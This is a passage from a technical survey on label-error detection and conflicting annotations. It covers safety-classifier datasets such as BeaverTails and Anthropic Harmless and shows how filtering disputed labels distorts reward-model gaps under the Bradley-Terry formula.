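### Detectors based on training dynamics

Other detectors track how a network's predictions change during training. Networks tend to fit labels that follow the general pattern first and memorise the exceptions later, so wrong labels tend to have a high loss early in training. A developer can keep the examples with low loss at that point and discard the rest.

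How well a trained model detects wrong labels depends heavily on when in training it is checked. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10N, a set of photographs labeled by human annotators. In the noisiest version, 40.2% of the labels are wrong. After two passes through the data, the loss separated wrong labels from right ones well. After 40 passes, the networks had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels, so flagging every photograph whose predicted class differed from its label caught at most 1% of the errors.

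Li and colleagues propose a detector that still works at this stage. It checks which of the network's parameters would change with further training on an example, ignoring the size of the change. A cat labelled "dog" produces a pattern unlike that of typical dogs, and the pattern fits better if the label is changed to "cat". Given a randomly chosen wrong label and a randomly chosen right one, the detector ranks the wrong one as more suspicious 94–96% of the time, compared with 73–76% for the loss.

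Removing the flagged examples and retraining raised accuracy by an average of 11.6 percentage points across 22 image settings with human, web-derived or artificial errors. Removing the same number at random changed accuracy by no more than two points. Confident learning improved accuracy about as much as the first method but required training four more models. These results are strong evidence for removing flagged examples when each input has a clear correct label, as most of these photographs do.

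*Dataset Cartography* (2020) measures the probability the model assigns to each example's recorded label after every pass through the training data, then calculates the mean (*confidence*) and standard deviation (*variability*). Plotting one against the other gives a map with three regions. Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, ambiguous ones have high variability, and hard-to-learn ones have low confidence and low variability. The paper finds that hard-to-learn examples are often errors, whereas ambiguous ones help a model perform well. A developer who deletes the ambiguous examples along with the hard-to-learn ones may therefore lose some of the most useful data.

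*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) describes two related detectors. *Area under the margin* tracks how far the network's score for the recorded class is above or below its highest score for any other class. SimiFeat compares each label with those of the most similar examples. It assumes that similar inputs have the same correct label, which is doubtful for two prompts that differ only in a word like "not".

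All these detectors treat a label that is hard to predict as probably wrong. According to Goswami and colleagues, most studies then remove the flagged examples.

### How many flagged labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Five crowdworkers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they checked a sample. On average, they confirmed 51% of the examples they checked as errors, with a range from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for audio clips. This puts the average error rate across the test sets at 3.3% or more.

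However, the researchers counted a label as an error whenever fewer than three of the five workers supported it, even when no answer had a majority. In IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, 725 of the 1,310 flagged reviews counted as errors. A majority chose the opposite label for only 173 of them, and the other 552 had no majority. If only the 173 are errors, IMDB's error rate is 0.7% rather than 2.9%.

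Confident learning also misses many errors. Experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet images and judged that 41% of the flagged ones had a label problem, as did 16% of the unflagged ones. This suggests that nearly 20% of ImageNet images have a label problem, compared with the 6% found through flagging. But in more than half of the unflagged cases, the experts thought both the recorded label and the model's alternative were correct.

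Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, measured missed errors more directly, because they had reviewed every label in their dataset of scanned documents. They found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the 40,000 test pages. They then ran confident learning with 11 different models. Depending on the model, 40% to 57% of the labels that confident learning flagged were wrong, but it found only 10.5% to 22.8% of all the wrong labels. Flagging every page where the model's top prediction differed from the label found 23.5% to 38.4% of them, with only slightly lower precision.

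The most accurate of the 11 models found the fewest errors, probably because many of the errors are systematic and a better model learns them better. The error rate is 31.3% for the category "letter" but 1.5% for "resume". About a third of the test pages also have a near-duplicate in the training data, which may have the same wrong label. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), a study of medical images, also reports that confident learning achieves its precision by missing many errors.

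### Removing flagged examples from MNLI

Judging whether a text is harmful depends on interpreting language, so evidence from language tasks is more relevant than evidence from photographs. MNLI is a dataset of about 400,000 sentence pairs, each labeled according to whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In her University of Washington thesis, *Comparing Methods for Automatic Identification of Mislabeled Data*, Sweeney (2021) applied dataset cartography, Cleanlab and a majority filter to MNLI.

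Each method flagged between 19,636 and 24,687 pairs. All three flagged "neutral" about twice as often as either of the other labels, although the three labels are about equally common in the data. Sweeney suggests this is because "neutral" lies between the other two in meaning and has fewer distinctive features, so models predict it with less confidence. If the same is true of harm labels, filters will remove borderline texts more often than clear ones.

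Sweeney relabelled 102 flagged pairs from each method without seeing the original labels. Her label differed from the original in 88% of the pairs from cartography, 55% from Cleanlab and 9.8% from the majority filter. The comparison is unfair to the majority filter, because she drew its sample from about 14,000 equally ranked pairs and the other two samples from the 500 most suspicious. She was also the only annotator, so some of the differences may be differences of judgement rather than errors in the original labels.

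For each method, she then deleted all the flagged pairs, retrained the model and tested it on HANS. This challenge set contains pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", which use the same words although the first does not entail the second. The model trained on all of MNLI classified 60.8% of the non-entailment pairs correctly. Accuracy on these pairs fell to 10.8% after removal with cartography, 9.1% with the majority filter and 0% with Cleanlab.

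Something about the retraining other than the deletions probably caused most of this drop. Sweeney also deleted equal numbers of pairs at random, and the scores fell almost as far, to between 9.2% and 11.0%, although losing a random 5% or 6% of the data should hardly matter. The filters may have caused the rest. They are likely to delete MNLI pairs that share words without entailment, even when the labels are correct, because those pairs are exceptions to a common pattern.

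Only Cleanlab did clearly worse than random deletion. The model trained after Cleanlab's deletions also scored 35.4% on MNLI's ordinary development set, barely better than guessing among three labels, compared with 76.0% after random deletion. Sweeney concludes that Cleanlab may have removed useful data. The training run may also have failed, which she can't rule out because she trained only one model per condition.

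### Tests on naturally ambiguous labels

*VariErr NLI* (2024) tries to separate errors from real disagreement. Four expert annotators labelled 500 ambiguous sentence pairs from MNLI and explained their choices. They then judged whether everyone's explanations, including their own, made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation. By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. With those removed, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the disagreement was not due to mistakes the annotators recognised.

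Several detectors then ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The table gives each detector's average precision, which is 100 if every error ranks above every valid label.

| Basis of the ranking | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 |
| Dataset cartography (mean confidence) | 22.8 |
| GPT-4, given the annotators' explanations | 31.3 |
| How many of the four annotators gave the label | 40.8 |
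| How often the other annotators accepted its explanations | 46.5 |
| Number of annotators, with ties broken by cartography | 50.4 |

Cartography was only modestly better than chance, and counting how many annotators chose a label beat every model. Combining the two worked best. Paying for extra labels on disputed inputs therefore provides information that a detector can't recover from single labels.

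A detector's flags also cannot replace data on annotator disagreement. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the label errors confident learning identified on CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised.

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) used four open language models to write explanations supporting each possible label and then to score those explanations. They counted a label as an error if every explanation for it scored below a threshold. The best combination of model and prompt reached an average precision of 26.8, and the others ranged from 13.6 to 22.6. These models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

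Zuo and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the errors. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the VariErr labels and measured how well the models predicted what share of 100 crowdworkers chose each label for other sentence pairs. They scored the predictions by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual shares match. Removing the labels that the annotators themselves had rejected made the predictions worse, raising the divergence from 0.170 to 0.251 for BERT and from 0.167 to 0.247 for RoBERTa.

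Removing the errors that language models had detected improved the F1 score, which measures how well the model picks a single label, in all 24 combinations of detector, prompt and trained model. But in 23 of the 24, it worsened the divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the way people's answers divide. This is probably because cleaning left more of the training pairs with only one label. The crowdworkers may also have made some of the same mistakes as the experts, in which case a model needs those mistakes in its training data to predict the crowd's answers.

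### Assumptions to test on safety and preference data

Each classical method, including Dawid-Skene, depends on some of these assumptions:

- Every input has one correct label, so a label conflict always contains an error.
- The flip rate depends only on the correct class and is no higher for borderline inputs.
- Annotators record the correct label more often than any other.
- Errors are unsystematic, so annotators do not share them and a model does not learn them from other examples.
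- A label that a model finds hard to predict is probably wrong, rather than unusual or disputed.
- The examples left after exclusion still represent the inputs that the final model will receive.

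## Conflicting labels in harmful-content classifier data

Harm labels can conflict because annotators judge the same text differently, or because a developer has pooled datasets that define harm differently.

### Annotators who disagree about the same text

Oesterling and colleagues had two OpenAI language models and three Qwen models label BeaverTails answers as safe or unsafe. Every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the items, including pairs from the same family. The items apparently all came from the drugs and weapons category, so the rate may differ elsewhere in the dataset. The researchers expect people to disagree more than models do. BeaverTails' own annotators agreed on safety labels about 82% of the time, so their disagreement rate of about 18% was near the top of the models' range.

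To find out what lay behind each annotator's labels, the researchers built a small model of each one:

1. GPT-4o listed the safety-relevant words and phrases in the data, and the researchers merged them into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
2. A program recorded which concepts occur in each text.
3. For each annotator, it learned a few rules of the form "unsafe if these concepts occur together" that reproduced the annotator's labels as well as possible.
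4. The researchers compared the rules. A rule that only one annotator follows shows where the two differ.

The rules reproduced 71–83% of the language models' BeaverTails labels. In a test with a known answer, one model was told to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The comparison recovered this difference.

The researchers used the rules to sort disagreements among human annotators into *operational failures* (slips), *policy ambiguity* (unclear instructions) and *value pluralism* (real differences in judgement). For example, some DICES annotators marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts labelled it safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover the case, so the researchers called it policy ambiguity. In another conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered kindly and changed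 the subject. Millennial annotators as a group labelled this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. The rules show which features of a text are associated with a verdict, but the researchers still had to decide what caused each disagreement.

Most demographic groups also had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe and the overall majority considered safe. Majority voting would label these conversations safe, so a classifier trained on those labels would get no information about the objections. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same criticism of majority voting, citing evidence that men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did.

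*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) studied which prompts people disagree about. A language model wrote prompts at 11 levels of harm, from benign to clearly harmful. The researchers selected 150, mostly from the middle of the range, and 100 people rated every one on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most at middle-to-high levels of harm. One disputed prompt asked which objects academic studies most often document in self-harm incidents. If these differences count as noise, the noise is instance-dependent, contrary to what confident learning and the basic Dawid-Skene model assume.

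Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included, while features of the prompt explained 27.3%. Similarly, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found low agreement in DICES (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but the disagreement was only weakly linked to demographics. The direction of a group difference can also vary. College-educated annotators rated the cough-and-tea conversation more strictly, but in *PluriHarms* more educated people tended to give lower harm ratings.

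Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted people's ratings significantly better when adapted to the individual, so part of the remaining variation is stable within a person rather than random. Recording annotators' age and education is therefore a poor substitute for keeping their individual labels.

Labeling instructions can also leave out whose harm counts. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators rated images as less harmful to themselves than to others, and the gap was larger for men than for women. If the instructions only ask whether an image is harmful, two annotators with the same opinions could give opposite labels because they have different victims in mind.

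### Pooled datasets

*CourtGuard* reports finding conflicting definitions of harm while testing a system on existing benchmarks. In this system, one language model argues that a response breaks a written policy, another defends the response, and a third decides. When the verdict contradicted a benchmark's label, the researchers investigated and changed the label only if three human auditors all agreed with the system's reasoning. This flipped 14.67% of the labels in their BeaverTails sample and 14.44% in ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

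They attribute many of the flips to differences in what the labels describe. ToxicChat has one label for toxicity and another for attempts to trick the chatbot, and some of its records have no response. A toxic message followed by an empty response can be correctly labelled "toxic" in ToxicChat and "safe" under a policy about responses. HarmBench, a test of attacks on chatbots, counts an attack as successful only if the response is an unambiguous instance of the harmful behaviour. Some of the failed attacks will be labelled unsafe under a policy that also forbids partial help.

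Other flips look like corrections of ordinary mistakes. For example, BeaverTails had "unsafe" labels on a description of foxglove that mentioned its medical use and warned of its toxicity, and on a summary of taxi driver demographics. *CourtGuard* calls the flipped labels "label noise" but also says that a flip doesn't mean the original benchmark was wrong. The second description is more accurate where the original labelers were answering a different question.

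Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), whose company FutureAGI sells safety classifiers, describe much larger changes to a pooled dataset in *Protect*. They combined public and private datasets covering toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model), and converted the old labels to "passed" or "failed". Many of the old labels seemed to depend on keywords rather than context, so they had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reconsider each label, and checked samples of its proposed changes themselves.

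Gemini, the stronger model, changed 20.90% of the 48,218 text labels. It moved 9,738 from "failed" to "passed" and only 341 the other way, so 97% of the changes made the data more permissive. This could be because text had originally been labeled "failed" for containing certain keywords, or because Gemini applied a more lenient standard than the original annotators. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

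Gemini's labels differed from a similar share of the original image labels, 20.33%, but the researchers decided to keep every original "failed" label, so they presumably rejected the 2,104 proposed changes from "failed" to "passed". This is a reasonable precaution if missing a harmful image is worse than blocking a harmless one, but it means the image and text classifiers learned from labels made under different rules.

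### Docta: estimating noise from neighbouring texts

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies classical label-noise methods directly to safety data. Its tool, Docta, treats the labels of similar texts as extra labels for the same text, much as Dawid-Skene uses labels from several annotators. Docta doesn't need a trained classifier or more than one label per text.

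Docta uses a language model to convert every text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. It then finds each text's two nearest neighbours and assumes that all three texts have the same correct label. It also assumes that labelling errors are independent and that the chance of an error depends only on the correct label (class-conditional noise).

Let $p$ be the share of texts that are really harmful, $h$ the probability that a harmful text has the label "harmful", and $f$ the probability that a harmless one does. The shares of single texts, pairs of neighbours and groups of three in which every label is "harmful" are then

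$$c_1 = ph + (1-p)f$$
$$c_2 = ph^2 + (1-p)f^2$$
$$c_3 = ph^3 + (1-p)f^3$$

Docta can count the three shares on the left, which leaves three equations with three unknowns. If the shares are 55%, 42.5% and 36.85%, the solution is $p = 0.5$, $h = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, so annotators miss 10% of harmful texts and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones. Swapping the two classes also solves the equations, so choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that labels are right more often than wrong. In practice, Docta searches numerically for the transition matrix that best fits the counts of all the label patterns.

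The next step is to rank the suspects. For each text, Docta calculates the share of its neighbours with each label and compares this with the text's own label. With two classes, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{q}{\sqrt{q^2 + (1-q)^2}}$$

where $q$ is the share of neighbours whose label matches. A text that matches nine of its ten neighbours scores 0.99, and one that matches three scores 0.39.

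The transition matrix determines how many suspect labels Docta changes. In the example, 5,500 of 10,000 texts are labeled "harmful", but 1,000 of those labels are mistakes, made on 20% of the 5,000 texts that are actually harmless. Docta therefore changes the labels of the 1,000 "harmful" texts with the lowest scores, and likewise of the 500 lowest-scoring "harmless" texts.

Zhu and colleagues built 11 datasets from five sources and changed an average of 6.16% of the labels. The table shows the four made from chatbot conversations. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF are related datasets from the same team, and the other two come from Anthropic.

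| Dataset | Harmless recorded as harmful | Harmful recorded as harmless | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 15.4% | 11.1% | 6.96% |
| SafeRLHF | 12.5% | 10.7% | 4.46% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 49.8% | 50.2% | 15.11% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 17.4% | 18.7% | 12.36% |

Docta changed only about half as many BeaverTails labels as its matrix suggests are wrong. The researchers see this as a sign that the cleaning is conservative.

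Some of the changes are plainly right. One BeaverTails question asked how to hack Amazon for free books, and the answer was that this can't be done legally. Docta changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". Other changes are harder to defend. Docta changed an explanation of how to siphon petrol from "unsafe" to "safe", but changed a description of lock-picking tools from "safe" to "unsafe". Both skills have lawful and unlawful uses, and it is hard to think of a policy that would require both changes. Docta presumably made them because the two examples had neighbours with different labels.

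### What went wrong with Anthropic Harmless

The estimates for Anthropic Harmless are close to 50% in both columns. According to the matrix, harmless and harmful conversations both have a 50.2% chance of being labeled "harmless", so the labels contain no information about harm.

The annotators compared two conversations and chose the less harmful one. To make a classification dataset, Zhu and colleagues split each pair, labelling the chosen conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful". These labels can be wrong even when the comparison is correct. If both conversations help with a crime, the "harmless" label is wrong, and if both are innocuous, the "harmful" label is wrong. The researchers attribute the low quality of the labels to this split.

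In one of the conversations that Docta flagged as mislabeled, the assistant gives advice on drugging someone in a bar. Docta changed the label from "harmless" to "harmful". But the annotator had said only that the conversation was less harmful than another one, which may well have been true.

The split probably also made nearest neighbours less useful. Most paired conversations differ only in the final response, so a conversation's nearest neighbour is often likely to be its former partner. The partner always has the opposite label, because the split gave each pair one of each label.

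Docta still changed 15.11% of the labels. BERT predicted the original labels with 49.72% accuracy and the new ones with 68.81%. Docta changes labels to match those of similar texts, which makes them easier to predict whether or not they describe harm correctly, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the new labels are right.

Zhu and colleagues also ran Docta with the pairs intact, joining the two conversations in each pair into one input with a label for which was more harmful. Docta then flagged only 5.4% of the labels as suspect, so most of the apparent errors had come from the conversion. As in duplicate matching, the input has to include everything the label describes.

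Anthropic Red-Team has a milder version of the problem. Its labels rate the harmfulness of a whole conversation on five levels. Zhu and colleagues reduced these to two, split the conversations into single exchanges, and gave each exchange its conversation's label. One exchange in which the assistant only asked what the user needed help with was therefore labeled "harmful". Docta changed 12.36% of the labels, some of which had probably been correct for the whole conversation.

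### Copies of the same text as neighbours

In BeaverTails, a text's nearest neighbours may be copies of the text itself. Zhu and colleagues say the dataset has more than 300,000 conversations. That matches the number of annotations in the larger release, which has less than a third as many unique question-answer pairs. They don't mention removing repeats. If they kept the repeats, any text with three or more annotations would have at least two other exact copies, each labelled by a different person.

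For those texts, Docta would be comparing different annotators' labels for the same text rather than labels for similar texts, and would mostly replace minority labels with the majority's. A rough calculation suggests this could account for all of its changes. If every text had three labels, the annotators' agreement rate would imply a two-to-one split on 27.5% of texts. One of the three labels on each of those texts would be in the minority, so minority labels would make up 9.2% of all labels, more than the 6.96% that Docta changed.

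The numbers don't prove that this happened. Some neighbours are probably different texts, because the matrix's flip rates of 11% and 15% are somewhat above the 10% implied by annotator agreement. Neighbours that are different texts can have different correct labels. BeaverTails has about six answers per question, and a refusal can have a similar vector to a harmful answer that repeats much of the question. Running Docta again with one record per unique text would show how much the copies affect the result.

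If the copies do explain most of the changes, the 6.96% is largely a measure of how often annotators disagreed.

### Tests on cleaned labels

Zhu and colleagues trained one version of BERT on the original labels and another on the cleaned ones. In one test, each version predicted held-out labels of the kind it had trained on. In a second test, both predicted only the labels that Docta had left unchanged, which the researchers call *consensus* labels.

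| Dataset | Own labels: original → cleaned | Consensus labels: original → cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 88.44% → 92.14% | 91.64% → 92.05% |
| SafeRLHF | 86.04% → 91.38% | 90.22% → 91.28% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 49.72% → 68.81% | 48.01% → 63.16% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 79.26% → 82.13% | 82.12% → 82.88% |

The gains on each version's own labels are largely due to cleaning making the test easier. If about 9% of the original BeaverTails labels contradict the majority on the same text, no classifier can predict many more than 91% of them, and BERT's 88.44% was already close to that limit. On the consensus labels, cleaning improved BeaverTails accuracy by only 0.4 points. This comparison is fairer because it tests both versions on the same labels, but it excludes every text whose label Docta changed, and those texts are the ones needed to check whether the changes were right.

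Zhu and colleagues collected some fresh human labels, which avoid the circularity. For BeaverTails, one person decided the correct labels for 200 random examples after reading explanations from ChatGPT. Measured against those decisions, cleaning raised label accuracy from 89.33% to 95.88%. This is encouraging, but the improvement amounts to about 13 labels, and ChatGPT's explanations may have influenced the person's decisions.

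A larger check on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, was much less favourable. In-house annotators reviewed 1,000 toxicity labels that Docta had changed and 1,000 that it hadn't. They judged that 415 of the changes corrected wrong labels and 585 made correct labels wrong. Most of those 585 were harmless comments that Docta had relabelled as toxic.

The annotators also found 189 errors among the unchanged labels. The researchers conclude that Docta found 68.71% of the errors, or 415 out of 604. But half of the sample consisted of changed labels, which make up only 4.82% of the dataset. Weighting changed and unchanged labels by their actual shares of the dataset lowers the proportion of errors found to about 10%. The estimated error rate also depends heavily on who judges. The same weighting implies that 20% of the original labels were wrong, whereas the person who read ChatGPT's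 explanations put the figure for Civil Comments at 9%.

Despite this, models trained on the cleaned labels did better on a test set labeled by the in-house annotators. BERT's F1 score rose from 47.33% to 53.89%. A likely reason is that toxic comments are rare, and Docta changed many labels to "toxic", which taught the model to flag more of them. A developer could try lowering the flagging threshold to get a similar effect without changing any labels.

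It is also circular for developers to recheck only the test labels that differ from their own classifier's output. Suppose a classifier matches 900 of 1,000 labels, and reviewers decide that it was right on 30 of the other 100. Its measured accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. If the reviewers had also checked the 900 matches and found 27 wrong labels, its accuracy would have been 90.3%.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports "de-noised" scores of this kind for a safety classifier based on a written constitution. Its developers checked the classifier's errors against the constitution and counted an error as a success if the benchmark's label was wrong. In *CourtGuard*'s audit too, nobody reviewed the labels the classifier agreed with, so the corrections could only help it, though they may all be right. Before the audit, *CourtGuard*'s best version had an accuracy of 75% on the BeaverTails sample, and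 WildGuard, a competing classifier, had 80%. Afterwards, both had 89%.

Avinash and colleagues apparently relabelled their test data too, because Gemini reviewed 48,218 text labels, the same number as in the training and test sets combined. High accuracy on that test set would show that the smaller classifier had learned to imitate Gemini, but not that Gemini's labels were correct.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

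The treatment of conflicting labels can change what a classifier blocks, especially if its two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose that letting a harmful text through (a miss) costs nine times as much as blocking a harmless one (a false alarm). If a text has probability $p$ of being harmful, letting it through has an expected cost of $9p$ and blocking it has an expected cost of $1-p$. Blocking is cheaper when

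$$9p > 1 - p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.1$$

So the classifier should flag anything with more than a 10% probability of harm. Now suppose three of ten annotators call a text unsafe.

| Treatment of the labels | What the classifier learns about this text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 30% probability of harm | Flagged |
| Majority vote | Probability of harm near zero | Passed |
| Exclusion | Nothing | Depends on similar texts |

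If 30% is the right probability, the expected loss is 2.7 for letting the text through and 0.7 for blocking it. The majority-vote label leads to the choice with the higher loss because it treats three objections out of ten the same as none. Excluding disputed texts forces the classifier to extrapolate from undisputed ones, even though the threshold matters most for borderline texts.

Whether 30% is the right probability depends on why the annotators disagreed. If 30% of users really would consider the text harmful, the soft label records that correctly. But suppose the text has one correct label, the annotators make independent errors, and harmful and harmless texts are equally common. With a flip rate of $e$, the odds that the text is harmful are

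$$\left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^{3-7}$$

With a flip rate of 10%, the odds of harm are 1 to 6,561. The three "unsafe" labels are almost certainly mistakes, so the majority label is right and the soft label would block a harmless text. With a flip rate of 40%, which is more plausible for a hard text, the probability of harm is 16.5%, and the classifier should flag the text. A developer who applies the average flip rate to every text will therefore be too confident about the hard ones.

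Developers sometimes make this trade-off without mentioning its drawbacks. Zhu and colleagues labeled a comment in Civil Comments as severely toxic if at least a tenth of the annotators said so, the same threshold as in the example, and used three-tenths for ordinary toxicity. These thresholds preserve minority objections better than a majority vote does, but the resulting label no longer shows whether a tenth of the annotators objected or all of them did.

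BeaverTails has too few labels per text to capture small differences in the probability that a text is unsafe. With three annotators, a single "unsafe" vote gives a soft label of 33%. If missing an unsafe text is considered nine times as bad as flagging a safe one, the classifier should therefore flag every disputed text, unless the labels on similar texts suggest a lower probability.

### When a written policy can supply the correct label

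If a classifier is meant to enforce a particular policy, a label can be wrong even when many people agree with it. Relabelling is then legitimate, provided that the policy determines the correct label. The refusal to help with hacking Amazon is an easy example because it is safe under BeaverTails' own guidelines, whatever the annotator thinks of hacking.

The chatbot that recommended tea for a cough is a harder case. One of the policies used in *CourtGuard*'s experiments forbids health advice without a clear disclaimer, so the reply seems unsafe if it had none. But the policy defines advice as personalised, definitive guidance for an individual situation. People applying it no longer have to judge harm in general, but they could reasonably disagree about whether suggesting tea meets that definition.

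A developer can test whether a policy settles a case by having several people apply it independently. If they disagree, the policy needs clarifying. In *CourtGuard*, three annotators used a single policy to label responses to nine kinds of attack, and their agreement was 0.786 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is far above the figure for DICES, although the scales differ and responses to attacks may be easier to judge. The label-flip audit is weaker evidence because its auditors judged reasoning the system had already supplied.

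The policy also has to be the one the classifier will enforce. *CourtGuard* gives the example of a healthcare company that wants to allow general wellness advice but not diagnoses. Under that company's policy, the tea recommendation is probably safe, but a stricter company could correctly label it unsafe. Adding a second policy document to *CourtGuard* raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.7%, so the choice of documents affects its verdicts.

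Developers who want to know how many people consider a text harmful need the annotators' votes, because a policy doesn't contain that information. Relabelling by policy destroys this evidence, as does removing annotators for inconsistency if their removal changes the majority verdict. Storing the policy's label next to the original votes takes little extra space, and the votes may be useful when the policy changes.

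## What a conflict tells a reward model

A reward model has to learn how much better one response is than another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it learns this from how often annotators disagree, so removing conflicting labels changes the rewards even when it also removes mistakes.

### A second reading of the agreement rate

BeaverTails annotators agreed on about 62% of helpfulness preferences. The flip-rate calculation turned this into an error rate of about 25% by assuming that every pair has a correct answer. Suppose instead that there are no correct answers, and that on every pair 75% of people prefer one response and 25% prefer the other. Two randomly chosen annotators then agree with probability

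$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$$

This is almost exactly the observed rate, and it involves no errors at all. Every label correctly records what one person preferred.

Collecting more labels per pair wouldn't show whether the conflicts are errors or differences in taste, because both predict the same distribution of votes. But the effect of keeping only pairs with three matching labels depends on which explanation is right. If the conflicts are errors, 96.4% of the remaining labels are correct. If tastes differ, a response that 75% of people prefer will appear in the remaining data to be preferred by 96.4%.

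Asking the same people the same question again would help identify the cause of the conflicts. A person's two answers should match only 62.5% of the time if the conflicts come from independent slips, but nearly always if they come from stable differences in taste.

### From votes to a reward gap

Suppose ten people compare responses A and B, and seven prefer A. If $d$ is the reward gap and $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers A, the log-likelihood of the votes is

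$$7\ln\sigma(d) + 3\ln\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

Its slope is $7 - 10\,\sigma(d)$, which is zero when $\sigma(d) = 0.7$. The best-fitting gap is therefore

$$d = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = \ln\frac{7}{3} \approx 0.85$$

The three votes for B keep the gap finite because, above 0.85, they pull it down more strongly than the other seven push it up.

The treatments of conflicting labels have very different effects on this pair:

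- Keeping all ten labels gives a gap of 0.85.
- A majority vote leaves a single label for A. The slope is then $1-\sigma(d)$, which is positive for every finite gap, so training on this pair alone pushes the gap towards infinity.
- Dropping the pair removes its influence. The reward model still gives both responses a score, but the gap depends on what the model learned from other pairs.

With ten votes, the standard error of the gap is $1/\sqrt{10 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.69$, so even a gap slightly below zero is plausible. A reward model estimates the gap more precisely by combining evidence from similar pairs.

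In practice, other pairs and limits on training keep the gap finite, but reward models can still become over-confident. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models.

Datasets with one label per pair record only one winner for each pair, but across many similar pairs they preserve the split in people's preferences, which majority votes exaggerate. Suppose a reward model cannot distinguish between 1,000 pairs, and 70% of people prefer the more detailed response in each. With one label per pair, about 700 labels favour detail and the model learns a gap of 0.85. If each label is instead the majority vote of three people, 78.4% favour detail and the gap grows to 1.29. With nine people per pair, it reaches 2.21.

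### Keeping only unanimous pairs

A stricter rule is to drop every pair on which annotators disagree. Suppose $n$ people label a pair independently, and each prefers A with probability $p$. All of them choose A with probability $p^n$, and all of them choose B with probability $(1-p)^n$. Among the pairs that survive, the log-odds of a label for A are

$$\ln\frac{p^n}{(1-p)^n} = n\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = n\,d$$

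Keeping only examples whose labels all match multiplies the reward gap by exactly the number of labels. With three labels, a gap of 0.85 becomes 2.54. The table shows the effect of this filter with three labels.

| People who prefer A | Reward gap | Pairs that survive | Surviving pairs labelled A | Gap after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 28% | 77% | 1.22 |
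| 70% | 0.85 | 37% | 93% | 2.54 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 52% | 98% | 4.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 73% | 99.9% | 6.59 |

Multiplying every reward by three doesn't change their ranking. But the filter removes three-quarters of the evenly split pairs and only about a quarter of the 90/10 pairs, so the reward model gets the least data on the closest comparisons.

The change of scale is also hard to notice. Rewards that are three times too large still fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly on the filtered data. If the developer filters the test set in the same way, the model will look well calibrated, although it predicts that 93% of people prefer a response when only 70% do.

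The multiplier is exact only for pairs with the same split. Suppose a reward model cannot tell apart two equally common kinds of pair, one that splits people 90/10 and one that splits them 50/50. Before filtering, 70% of the labels favour A. After filtering, 87% do, which gives a gap of 1.91 instead of the 2.54 that the multiplier would give.

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) applies the rule to corrections of grammatical errors. A pair entered the training data only if three language-model judgements agreed. Human annotators checked 50 pairs that had passed and 50 that had failed with a two-to-one split. They reached a consensus on 62% of the first group and 38% of the second. The filter favoured pairs that people also found clearer, but it discarded many on which people could agree. The paper also finds that unanimous verdicts are more accurate than majority votes.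 That supports using the filter to find the better response, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the gaps are the right size.

### What a larger gap does to the language model

The size of the gap matters because the next stage of training trades higher rewards against movement away from the starting model, or *reference policy*. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution. With $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the trained model produces response $y$ with probability

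$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

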